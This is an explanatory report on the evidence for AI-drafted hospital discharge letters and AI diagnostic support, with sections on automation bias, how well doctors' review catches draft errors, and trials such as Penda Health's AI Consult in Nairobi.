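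The largest comparison, from the London hospital group Imperial College Healthcare, favoured the drafts. Carenzo and colleagues had tested the group's early prototype on only nine unseen stays. Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published the follow-up, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*, in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026. According to Imperial College London, the tool used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model related to the one used in Groningen.

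The study covered 1,294 hospital stays, using the AI draft for 645 of them and the original doctor's letter for the other 649. Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge letters assessed them without knowing their source. They judged 92% of the drafts and 70% of the doctors' letters fit to sign with at most minor changes. They also rated the drafts higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone.

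The drafts led by 22 points and easily passed the noninferiority test. A rough calculation from the percentages puts their true advantage between 18 and 26 points, far above any margin a hospital might choose. The real range is somewhat wider because 12 people read more than 100 letters each on average, so one lenient or strict reader can affect many results. But no plausible correction for this would put the drafts behind the doctors' letters.

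Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that the drafts were also less likely than doctors' letters to score 3 or more for potential harm from missing or wrong information. For the clinical summary, 26.2% of drafts and 45.1% of doctors' letters scored that high. For the plan and requested actions, which a GP has to act on, the shares were 26.8% and 51.5%.

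The same readers would have signed nearly all the drafts after small changes at most, yet judged that about a quarter could do harm. This is possible because a small edit, such as adding "repeat chest X-ray in six weeks", can repair a dangerous fault. The 92% therefore measures how little work the drafts need, and a hospital can count them as safe only if the signing doctor notices what is missing. Imperial warns in its own account that the drafts sometimes contained incorrect information.

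Fellow doctors would have refused three in ten of the letters written by the hospital's own doctors or sent them back for more than minor changes. Half of all the doctors' letters had a plan section that scored 3 or more for harm. The drafts did better partly because they were good and partly because the doctors' letters were often poor.

### Ratings from daily work

Ratings from an ordinary ward look less favourable. Krefting, Förster and colleagues describe a tool at the German Heart Centre in Munich in *AI-Generated Discharge Summaries in Clinical Practice*. A language model on the hospital's own network drafts cardiology letters from diagnoses, procedures, medicines, laboratory results, scan reports and notes, following standard templates. The doctors who used it filled in 96 feedback forms over 107 sessions.

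The doctors gave the drafts 3.21 out of 5 overall. Writing style, structure and medical terminology scored about the same, while clinical focus scored lower, at 2.99. In a direct comparison with manually written letters, the drafts scored 2.51. If the midpoint of that scale meant "as good as a manual letter", as it usually does, the doctors found the drafts somewhat worse.

The average draft needed 6.1 corrections, but the number ranged from none to 30, so a doctor cannot tell beforehand how long a draft will take to correct. The doctors rated the potential harm of uncorrected errors at 2.16 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). Krefting and colleagues conclude that the tool can reduce doctors' workload, particularly in simple cases, though they give no figures for time saved.

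### Why the results diverge

The four studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | San Francisco | Groningen | London | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Model on the hospital's network |
| Sample | 100 pairs | 292 pairs | 645 drafts, 649 doctors' letters | 96 feedback forms |
| Readers | 22 senior doctors | 8 clinicians | 12 doctors who write letters | Doctors using the tool |
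| Knew the source? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Checked against | Notes from the stay | Nothing beyond the two letters | Full electronic record | Their own work with the patient |
| Drafts against doctors' letters | Level | Level in total, less trusted | Better | Somewhat worse |

The age of the model explains less than one might expect. The London drafts, written by GPT-4o mini, beat the doctors' letters by a wide margin, while the Groningen drafts, written by the larger GPT-4o, only matched them. The London team had written its prompt with doctors, for two sections of one national letter format. In Groningen, one vendor's prompt served every department from dentistry to neurology, and correctness scores varied most in neurology and emergency medicine. OpenAI released the newest GPT model in these studies, GPT-4o mini, in July 2024, so a hospital buying a tool today would probably get a stronger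 model.

The quality of the doctors' own letters probably matters more. In San Francisco, they scored 0.36 out of 7 for overall potential harm, which left little room for improvement. In London, about half scored 3 or more. The scales and readers differed, so the figures can't be converted, but the gap is too wide to come from the scales alone. A hospital can therefore learn little from results elsewhere until it has checked a sample of its own letters. A machine draft may introduce omissions if those letters are already careful and complete, while even a mediocre tool may help if they resemble London's.

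The Groningen tool writes only the hospital course, while the Munich tool assembles a whole cardiology letter, with medicines, results and recommendations. Each added section can contain mistakes. Cardiologists may also be demanding readers of letters in their own field, whereas some readers in Groningen judged letters from outside their specialty.

The Munich doctors were handling the cases, so they could see when a draft missed the point of the stay, which may explain the low mark for clinical focus. The readers in London and San Francisco had the record but had never met the patient, so they could check a potassium level but not whether the letter reflected what the team was worried about.

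Three of the four studies tested drafts that no doctor had edited, but hospitals would send out edited ones. The evidence that editing improves drafts is mixed. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial with simulated cases, edited drafts scored highest and unedited ones lowest. According to JUCM, an American journal of urgent care medicine, edited notes in a South Korean emergency department scored higher than notes written by hand, but the unedited drafts scored higher for completeness than the edited ones.

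Nearly all of this evidence concerns short stays. The San Francisco team included only stays of three to six days on a single service, and it excluded records of more than 31,000 tokens, the limit of the model available when the team planned the study. In the London study, the median age was 46 and the median stay was three days. The woman with pneumonia, who is 78 and stays for six days, would be among the harder cases in either study, though she is a fairly simple patient. Letters take longest to write and leave the most room for error when a patient spends, for example, five weeks in hospital, moves from surgery to intensive care and back, and sees four specialist teams. Drafts might save the most time on these letters, but the studies provide almost no evidence on how good such drafts would be.

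### What the comparisons leave out

All these studies compare drafts only with letters that doctors finished. In the Groningen test week, 1,065 patients went home, but only 300 had one that the researchers could use. The comparison left out the rest, including any whose letters came late. A late letter may do more harm than a badly written one. Williams and colleagues cite research in which patients without a letter had a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days, though the missing letter may not be the cause, because sicker patients or more chaotic cases may be less likely to get one. A fair test would compare a draft that is ready on the day of discharge with whatever the GP has by then, which is often nothing.

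None of the four teams followed the patients. Readers estimated the harm that errors could cause, but nobody checked whether a patient missed a scan or took the wrong tablets because of a letter. One reason is that such a study would have to be very large. Suppose 15 in every 100 patients return to hospital within a month, and better letters would prevent one of those readmissions. A trial would need nearly 20,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. Missed follow-up tests and medication errors would be more sensitive measures, but someone would have to look for them in the records of hundreds of GP practices.

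The studies also rarely include the doctors who receive the letters. The San Francisco study came closest, with eight readers from primary care and nursing facilities. Both groups found the drafts more concise than the doctors' letters but less comprehensive. The three primary care doctors rated the doctors' letters 3.07 out of 5 for concision and the drafts 3.51, which suggests that length bothers the doctors who receive them. But the readers were judging old letters about patients they didn't know, so they did not have to decide whether to restart a blood pressure tablet the next morning, or ring the ward because the letter did not say. Imperial's researchers plan to study next whether GPs find the drafts useful and easy to work with.

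## Whether the signing doctor catches the errors

The claim that letters are a low-risk use depends on the signing doctor finding the mistakes in the draft. Researchers have only recently started to measure how often doctors find them.

### What checking a draft takes

A doctor can check a draft from memory or against the record. Memory works well if the same doctor has looked after the patient throughout, but a six-day stay usually includes a weekend or a change of shift. A doctor who took over on day 5 would know that the 78-year-old woman with pneumonia walks with a frame and is going home with two more days of antibiotics. But that doctor may never have opened the day 2 notes, which mention the possible lesion on her X-ray.

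A doctor can check what a draft states quickly, because each statement needs only one matching note and a draft of 124 words, the average in Groningen, holds perhaps a dozen statements. Finding an omission takes longer. The doctor has to read the whole record, decide what the GP needs to know and then see whether the draft includes it, which is most of the work of writing the letter. A review thorough enough to find omissions would therefore use up much of the time the draft saves. A quick review will mostly catch faults that are visible on the page, but nearly all the most serious errors in San Francisco were omissions.

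*For the record*, a review of voice software in dentistry and other fields, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But when speech recognition gets a word wrong, the word often looks odd in its sentence, whereas a language model seldom writes a sentence that looks odd. A language model can also shift the emphasis of a case without stating anything false, and *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI scribes, lists such shifts among the changes that a reader may not notice from the text alone.

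*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight asymmetry" to mean that someone has to verify a machine's output without enough time, knowledge or authority to do it. The idea was developed from 64 Reddit threads, most of them about sending patients home rather than about AI, so it describes how review could fail but not how often it does. Groningen is an example of missing authority, because a doctor who sees the tool make the same mistake every week can correct each letter, but nobody at the hospital can correct the prompt.

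### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Researchers observed it in aircraft cockpits long before language models existed, and drafted letters have several features that encourage it.

One reason a signing doctor may miss a model's errors is that they are as well phrased as everything else it writes. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) describes such output as "fluent whether or not it is correct". A tired junior doctor's careless letter usually looks careless, so a senior colleague knows to read it closely. Time pressure adds to the problem, because a doctor with six patients waiting to go home saves several minutes by signing now, while the consequences of a missed error fall on somebody else weeks later.

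People also check less, reasonably, when a tool has a good track record. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool makes a dangerous mistake in 20 of every 100 drafts, and doctors who know it is unreliable catch 16 of them, so four get through. The hospital then buys a better tool, which makes a dangerous mistake in only five of every 100 drafts. A doctor who signs two letters a day now sees one about every two weeks and gets used to drafts that are fine. If the staff catch only one of the five mistakes, four still get through. A hospital therefore can't assume that a better tool will lead to safer letters.

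Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed 126 staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2026. Of these, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT and mostly for letters and discharge summaries. On average, these users reported checking 70% of the outputs line by line, and 36 of them had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care. Users who trusted the output more checked less of it, though the correlation was modest (−0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). A survey can't show whether trust caused the lighter checking. People also tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figure is probably below 70%.

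Drafts influence doctors even when the doctors edit them. The early evidence concerned replies to patients' messages. In a simulation, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had six radiation oncologists answer invented questions from cancer patients, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The edited replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to what the same doctors had written alone. Unaided, the doctors wrote less and told patients more directly what to do, whereas the drafts devoted more words to background. TechTarget reports that the researchers considered doctors necessary for adding instructions to the replies. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models probably give better advice, but the doctors' habit of building on the text in front of them doesn't depend on the model's age and appears again in later work on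 discharge notes.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a set of drafted replies, four of which contained deliberate errors. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. They may have been less careful than usual because they did not know the patients and nobody could come to harm. But they also had no patients waiting, which may have made the errors easier to catch.

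### Which errors got through in a children's emergency department

The most detailed figures on discharge papers come from *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a randomised trial posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, staff put together the papers from standard templates. For the other, a downloadable language model running on the hospital's own machines wrote a draft, which a doctor could edit before signing. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had papers drafted by the model.

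The trial mainly tested whether families understood the visit better. At follow-up, their accounts matched the record equally well in both groups. Almost a quarter of the children were missing from the analysis, which weakens this result more than it weakens the findings about editing.

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The model had added 22 statements that the record didn't support, and the doctors removed 18 of them. It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors caught only six. Altogether, 20 of these 44 errors remained in the documents doctors signed.

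With only 22 errors of each type, the true detection rate could lie anywhere between about 61% and 93% for unsupported additions and between 13% and 48% for wrong expansions. These ranges do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A more likely explanation is that doctors were checking from memory. A doctor who examined a child an hour ago knows that nobody arranged a scan, so an invented scan stands out. A wrong expansion is a normal medical phrase in a plausible place, and the doctor could catch it only by checking the original shorthand in the notes, which they have no particular reason to reopen.

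Raters found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. This is only partly reassuring, because with 58 drafted records a true rate of one in 20 could still produce a count of zero. The setting also made errors easier to catch, since emergency visits are short and the signing doctor has often seen the patient the same day. Yesil's account gives no figure for omissions, which are the hardest errors for a doctor to catch from memory.

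### When editing removes good material

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues studied how editing changes a whole note in an emergency department in Seoul. They trained a small model further on 592 of the hospital's discharge notes and ran it on the hospital's own machines. Six emergency doctors wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases in a different order. Three other doctors then scored all the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

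| Average score | Written by hand | Raw draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and correct. For patients who had needed a specialist's opinion, the raters found the unedited drafts more useful than the edited ones. These results call for caution, because the losses were about a tenth of a point and the raters, who read each draft six times alongside different doctors' versions, may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first reading of each case, the differences in completeness and correctness were no longer significant. Still, the doctors' edits mostly shortened the drafts, when their review is supposed to make them more correct.

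The doctors also worked faster with a draft, taking a median of 32 seconds per note compared with 69.5 seconds by hand. Some of that saving must come from having written up the same cases earlier in the day. In 32 seconds a doctor can read and trim a paragraph, but hardly has time to check the record.

An audit of the 50 drafts found one invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions. The doctors' handwritten notes lacked the same items in 21 of 36 instances, and Song and colleagues conclude that these details were probably minor. They did not report how often the doctors restored the missing items when editing the drafts, which is the figure a hospital would most want.

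Editing did seem to improve the drafts in a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 eye doctors wrote letters for six simulated patients. Edited discharge summaries averaged 7.8 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for those doctors wrote alone and 6.0 for unedited drafts. Only one specialist scored each case, so the ratings depend a good deal on individual taste. Editing may have helped more in Kyoto because the drafts came from a small, fast model that filled in a template, which left more to fix, and because the doctors spent over six minutes on each summary. That was about a minute less than doctors without drafts spent, a difference that could be due to chance.

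In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) gave ten residents (doctors still in specialist training) at NYU Langone Health in New York ten minutes to read each patient's record. The residents then had three minutes to improve each of two hospital course summaries, one written by a doctor and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They covered 100 stays of four to eight days.

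The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors'. Senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions. They found the model's more complete and about equally concise, but with more invented content, by about one point on a ten-point scale. The residents had just spent ten minutes with the record, and had no reason to trust a machine because they did not know which text came from one, yet they left some inventions in place. Few doctors on a busy ward would get that much time to read.

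### What edit counts can't tell a hospital

Hospitals and vendors like to track how much of the text doctors change, because software can calculate this automatically. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, is a common measure in research on drafted replies. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. The vendor reported the percentage of text that doctors edited, but the doctors assessed only 356 notes for errors.

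The same edit rate can mean opposite things. Doctors who change almost nothing may have excellent drafts or may not be reading them, and doctors who change a lot may be fixing mistakes or adjusting the style. In New York, the residents altered nearly a third of the model's wording, but a measure of meaning changed by only 2.4%. In the children's emergency department, doctors edited 83% of drafts, which would look like careful review on a dashboard, but 16 of 22 wrong expansions still went out.

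Review time has a similar weakness, though very short times are useful because a doctor who signs a two-page letter after eight seconds has not read it. A doctor who signs after 12 minutes may have read it twice or taken a phone call.

A hospital can measure what review catches by keeping the raw drafts, taking a random sample of signed letters, and having a clinician who was not involved compare each letter with its draft and the patient's record. This gives the share of draft errors that survived review, which was 45% for the two types counted in the children's trial. Yesil recommends that audits compare drafts with final records. The practice is far from routine, and *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that no established standards exist for audit trails of how a clinical note was produced. Without the stored draft, an auditor can find a mistake in a letter but can't tell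 whether the model or the doctor made it.

### Ways to strengthen the check

The most common aid is a link from each sentence to its source passage, like the citations in Stanford's tool. Links shorten the search for the matching note, so they should help doctors catch invented or incorrect details. They don't help with omissions, since a missing sentence has no link. Atiku and colleagues argue that links help only reviewers who have the time and expertise to use them, and cite research in which explanations did not reliably lead people to trust a system the right amount. Links may even reassure doctors who never click on them.

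For abbreviations, the software could more simply print the original shorthand beside the expansion, such as "PT" next to "physiotherapy", so that the doctor sees the guess without opening anything. A hospital could also expand abbreviations from an approved list instead of using the model, and leave ambiguous ones as they are.

Lists of points to check, such as the one in NHS England's prototype, direct doctors' attention to particular problems. Past errors can help decide what belongs on a list. When Williams and colleagues examined GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits, hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan, while omissions were concentrated in the patient's history and the physical examination. A standing reminder to compare those parts with the notes would take little effort. But doctors may assume the list is complete. The list for the woman with pneumonia left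 out the outstanding blood test, and a doctor who dealt with its two points might well sign with more confidence than before. NHS England's tests on synthetic notes can't show whether this happens.

Planting errors in draft letters would directly measure how carefully doctors check them, and might also keep doctors alert. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into an ordinary X-ray. A hospital could put a known mistake into one draft in 50, record whether the doctor removes it, and have the software correct it before the letter is sent. The study by Biro and colleagues shows that this method can expose weak review in a simulation. On a ward, however, a failure in the correction step would send a false statement to a GP, and some doctors would resent the deception. Training sessions with simulated patients avoid both problems,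 though doctors who know they are being tested will probably read more closely.

All these measures take time. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, a proposal for controls on AI-written hospital records, argues that drafting tools shift the burden from writing to vigilance. If a hospital uses all the time saved on writing to see more patients, doctors lose the time they were supposed to spend checking.

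### What junior doctors would no longer practise

To write a discharge letter, a junior doctor has to go through a patient's whole stay and decide what mattered. A trainee who has to explain in four lines why a patient's kidneys got worse finds out whether they understand it. If a model drafts every letter, trainees will still read summaries but will rarely have to write one from a messy record. They would then get little practice at deciding what a good letter should contain, which a doctor needs to know to find omissions in a draft.

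Direct evidence for this worry is scarce. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* states that long-term reliance on AI can erode clinical judgement, particularly during training, but this is a general remark in a review of another subject. In Seoul, the doctor who missed the invented splint was the least experienced, but that was a single mistake. The Kyoto researchers found no statistically significant difference between junior residents and more senior doctors, though with 17 participants they could have detected only a very large one.

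Trainees might lose little if AI drafted the letters. Many write letters late and in a hurry, about patients they barely met, and rarely hear from the GP whether the letter was useful. Probably nobody learned much medicine from clearing Basildon's backlog. A trainee might learn more by spending the same time comparing a draft with the record, with a senior doctor pointing out what the trainee and the draft had both missed.

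Trainees could keep some of the practice by writing the plan and the requested actions before seeing the AI draft, then comparing the two. This would also prevent the draft from steering their advice in the way Chen and colleagues observed. To find out whether the skill declines, a hospital could compare trainees who have used drafts for a year with trainees who have not. Both groups would write a few letters unaided from the same records, and GPs would mark them without knowing which group wrote each one.

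## How generative AI performs in diagnosis and treatment decisions

The case for starting with discharge letters depends on language models being less ready for diagnosis and treatment, which was easy to show two or three years ago. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, researchers who tested ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 found it about 72% accurate in clinical decisions overall. A year later, Goh and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access to GPT-4 therefore did worse than the model alone, perhaps because they stuck to their initial diagnosis.

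That result is still widely quoted, but doctors working with a model have done better in later trials. In 2025 the same group published a trial of GPT-4 for treatment decisions, with 92 doctors. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as the model alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers have begun to test them on patients.

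### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Science* published the results in October 2026, together with a company announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

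*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how a case runs. Each case opens with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and failing lungs. The doctor or AI system then asks questions, orders tests, or commits to a single final diagnosis.

A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full published case and reveals a finding only when it is specifically requested. It rejects an order for "blood work" but answers an order for a particular blood count. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. At first it replied that such results were not available, but this revealed which lines of inquiry were dead ends. A second model, the Judge, scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A 4 or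 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be much the same.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely illnesses, one picks the tests, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests with little value, and the fifth checks the others' work.

Most of the diagnostic skill comes from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of the cases by itself and 79.9% as part of Microsoft's MAI-DxO. MAI-DxO made a larger difference to the estimated cost of testing, which fell from $7,850 to $2,397 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy from MAI-DxO than o3 did. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the best scores in the *Science* version came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.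 Hospitals can therefore expect similar performance from general models as they improve, with or without MAI-DxO.

### What the simulation leaves out

The doctors in the comparison were generalists working alone. At a large hospital, a generalist with one of these cases would call a specialist, so 36% does not measure how often such patients are correctly diagnosed there. Nori and colleagues ask whether it is fairer to compare the AI with a single doctor or a whole hospital team. For a clinic with no specialist to call, a single doctor is about the right comparison.

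Every patient in the published hard cases was also seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose 1,000 people see a GP about tiredness and ten of them have a dangerous disease. A system that finds nine of the ten, but wrongly suspects one in ten of the others, would send 99 people for tests they don't need. Only about one alarm in 12 would be right. A score of 83% on people who are all ill does not show how often this would happen.

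The information is also cleaner than what doctors get on a ward. The Gatekeeper replies in clinical language, whereas real patients forget when the pain began or give the nurse and the doctor different accounts. It has access to the final diagnosis, and the test results it invents fit the rest of the case, while real results are sometimes misleading.

Another worry is that the published cases may have been in a model's training data. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases and found similar scores on them. This is reassuring for 2025 models but less so for newer ones, whose training data may include discussions of those cases.

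Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who examine the patients separately. EconoTimes reports that the company has given no start date.

### Real records, with the answer removed

Another *Science* paper, from April 2026, tested AI in conditions closer to daily work. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of actual emergency patients at three points, from triage to admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The model, already old when the paper appeared, matched and often outperformed the doctors. In the early cases it gave the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, 67% of the time (Rock-Torcivia, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more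 accurately than physicians*, 2026).

Hospital records are a better test than published cases, but they contain much of the clinicians' own thinking. A triage nurse decides which complaints to write down, and an order for an unusual blood test shows what somebody suspected. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested seven models on Chinese hospital records with the diagnoses removed, asking each for its ten best guesses. The records still included descriptions of scans and tissue samples, which existed only because a doctor had thought to order them, so a model that named the disease was building on the doctors' reasoning.

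*Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (HealthDay, 2026) summarises a study in which Rao and colleagues found that models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that still fit while the doctor waits for more results. For the 78-year-old woman with pneumonia, cancer has to stay on that list until the second X-ray. A model that settled on pneumonia would be right about why she came in but could miss the more dangerous illness.

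The finding probably overstates the problem for current tools, because the researchers had switched off web search and reasoning, and the newest models did best. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a July 2026 study of 40 rare diseases, three of the four models named 90% correctly. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes listed the right disease when its first choice was wrong.

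### A second opinion in Nairobi

The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and work much as a GP would. Since 2025 many of them have used AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o. As an officer fills in a patient's record, the software sends the notes to the model at set moments, such as when the officer enters a diagnosis or a treatment. If the model's reply indicates a serious problem, the officer gets a red alert and decides what to do about it.

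An earlier version gave suggestions only when officers asked for help. They were accurate, but *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* (Thitu, 2025) reports that few officers used the tool because it interrupted their work.

Michigan Public (2026) reports a case in which the tool worked well. It prompted a clinical officer named Njeri to check an infant, and when she listened to his chest she heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. A specialist confirmed it. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. The software could not hear the heart itself, but it helped by prompting her to examine him.

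OpenAI and Penda published the first results in July 2025, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* treats these figures as promising but far from conclusive. OpenAI and Penda had an interest in the outcome, and a fall in recorded errors doesn't show that patients got better.

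*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult in 16 Penda clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. A panel of experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

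| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Feverish patients given antibiotics | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

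None of these differences is convincing evidence of better health. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. When Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data fit anything from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may have reduced failures, but probably only modestly.

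The written record did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis, a thorough note and a suitable treatment plan when the officer had used the tool. The odds were about 1.7 times as high for each. If 70% of plans had been suitable without the tool, about 80% would have been suitable with it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this finding in its headline. But some of the gain may come from AI Consult working as a documentation tool, since a prompt to record a symptom produces a better note even if the patient gets the same tablets.

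Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases. Officers may have had reasons that were not in the notes, such as a patient who could not afford a test. But much sound advice seems to have gone unused, as in the trial by Goh and colleagues in 2024. These officers often set aside correct advice, whereas doctors who review drafted letters tend to let the model's mistakes through.

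### The cost of waiting

Critics of starting with paperwork can make a strong case from these results. Diagnostic error is a major source of harm to patients, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), and a late or clumsy letter usually does less damage than a missed heart attack. If models now diagnose better than a lone generalist, patients are harmed by diagnostic errors that a model might have caught during each year that hospitals spend practising on letters. That harm would go unrecorded, because the patients never learn what a second opinion would have caught.

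The argument is strongest where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. More doctors would help, and so would better decisions by existing staff. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

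The Nairobi trial can be used to roughly estimate the harm from delaying adoption. If a network with 500,000 visits a year achieved the trial's best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a year's delay would mean 2,500 more failed treatments. Running the model would cost about four cents a patient. The estimate is uncertain, because the trial's range for a network this size runs from 6,500 failures avoided to 500 added. It would therefore be a mistake to read "no significant difference" as "no benefit", or to quote the 2,500 without the range.

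A well-staffed hospital in Boston or Groningen is likely to lose less by waiting to use generative AI in clinical decisions. A patient there may see several doctors in a day, and a second opinion from software adds less when colleagues already provide one. Even Penda may be a poor place to look for a large effect, because it audits its clinicians regularly and started from a fairly high standard.

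### Why hospitals still hesitate

Generative AI's success on written cases has not yet led to better health for patients. Scott and colleagues wanted pragmatic trials before hospitals adopted decision support. AI Consult has now been tested in one, but the trial did not meet its main target. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harms. They estimate that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

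Discharge letters have not met that standard either. None of the four main studies that compared AI drafts with doctors' letters followed the patients afterwards, so decision support now has better evidence on patient outcomes than letters do, even though letters are supposed to come first. Reviewers reasonably require stronger evidence for clinical tools, because a bad recommendation can affect a patient directly. But that stricter requirement doesn't mean researchers have found stronger evidence for letters.

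Missing information is harder to fix. If a drafting tool has no record of a phone call between two specialists, the letter will omit it, and the GP may ring to ask. An advice tool without that record may recommend the drug the specialists had just ruled out. The model's medical knowledge cannot supply the missing information, and a stronger model would only make the recommendation more persuasive. Better questions might help, since MAI-DxO performs well partly by requesting information it lacks, but on a ward somebody still has to stop and answer.

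There is also not always a right answer to check against. In the Nairobi trial, officers with the tool classed 50% of patients as at risk of diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it. The lower figure could mean worse screening, but Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had already identified some of those patients as diabetic, so they no longer belonged in the at-risk group. A hospital monitoring such a tool would face this kind of ambiguity every week.

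Responsibility is also harder to assign for clinical advice. A doctor who signs a discharge letter already answers for it, whoever drafted it. An officer who dismisses a red alert leaves a written warning in the file, and if the child gets worse, a lawyer may ask why. An officer who follows a wrong alert has given a treatment that nobody present would have chosen. Either way, a nervous clinician may think it sensible to order another test, which costs the patient money and may find something harmless. Stricter device rules for advice tools add to the caution.

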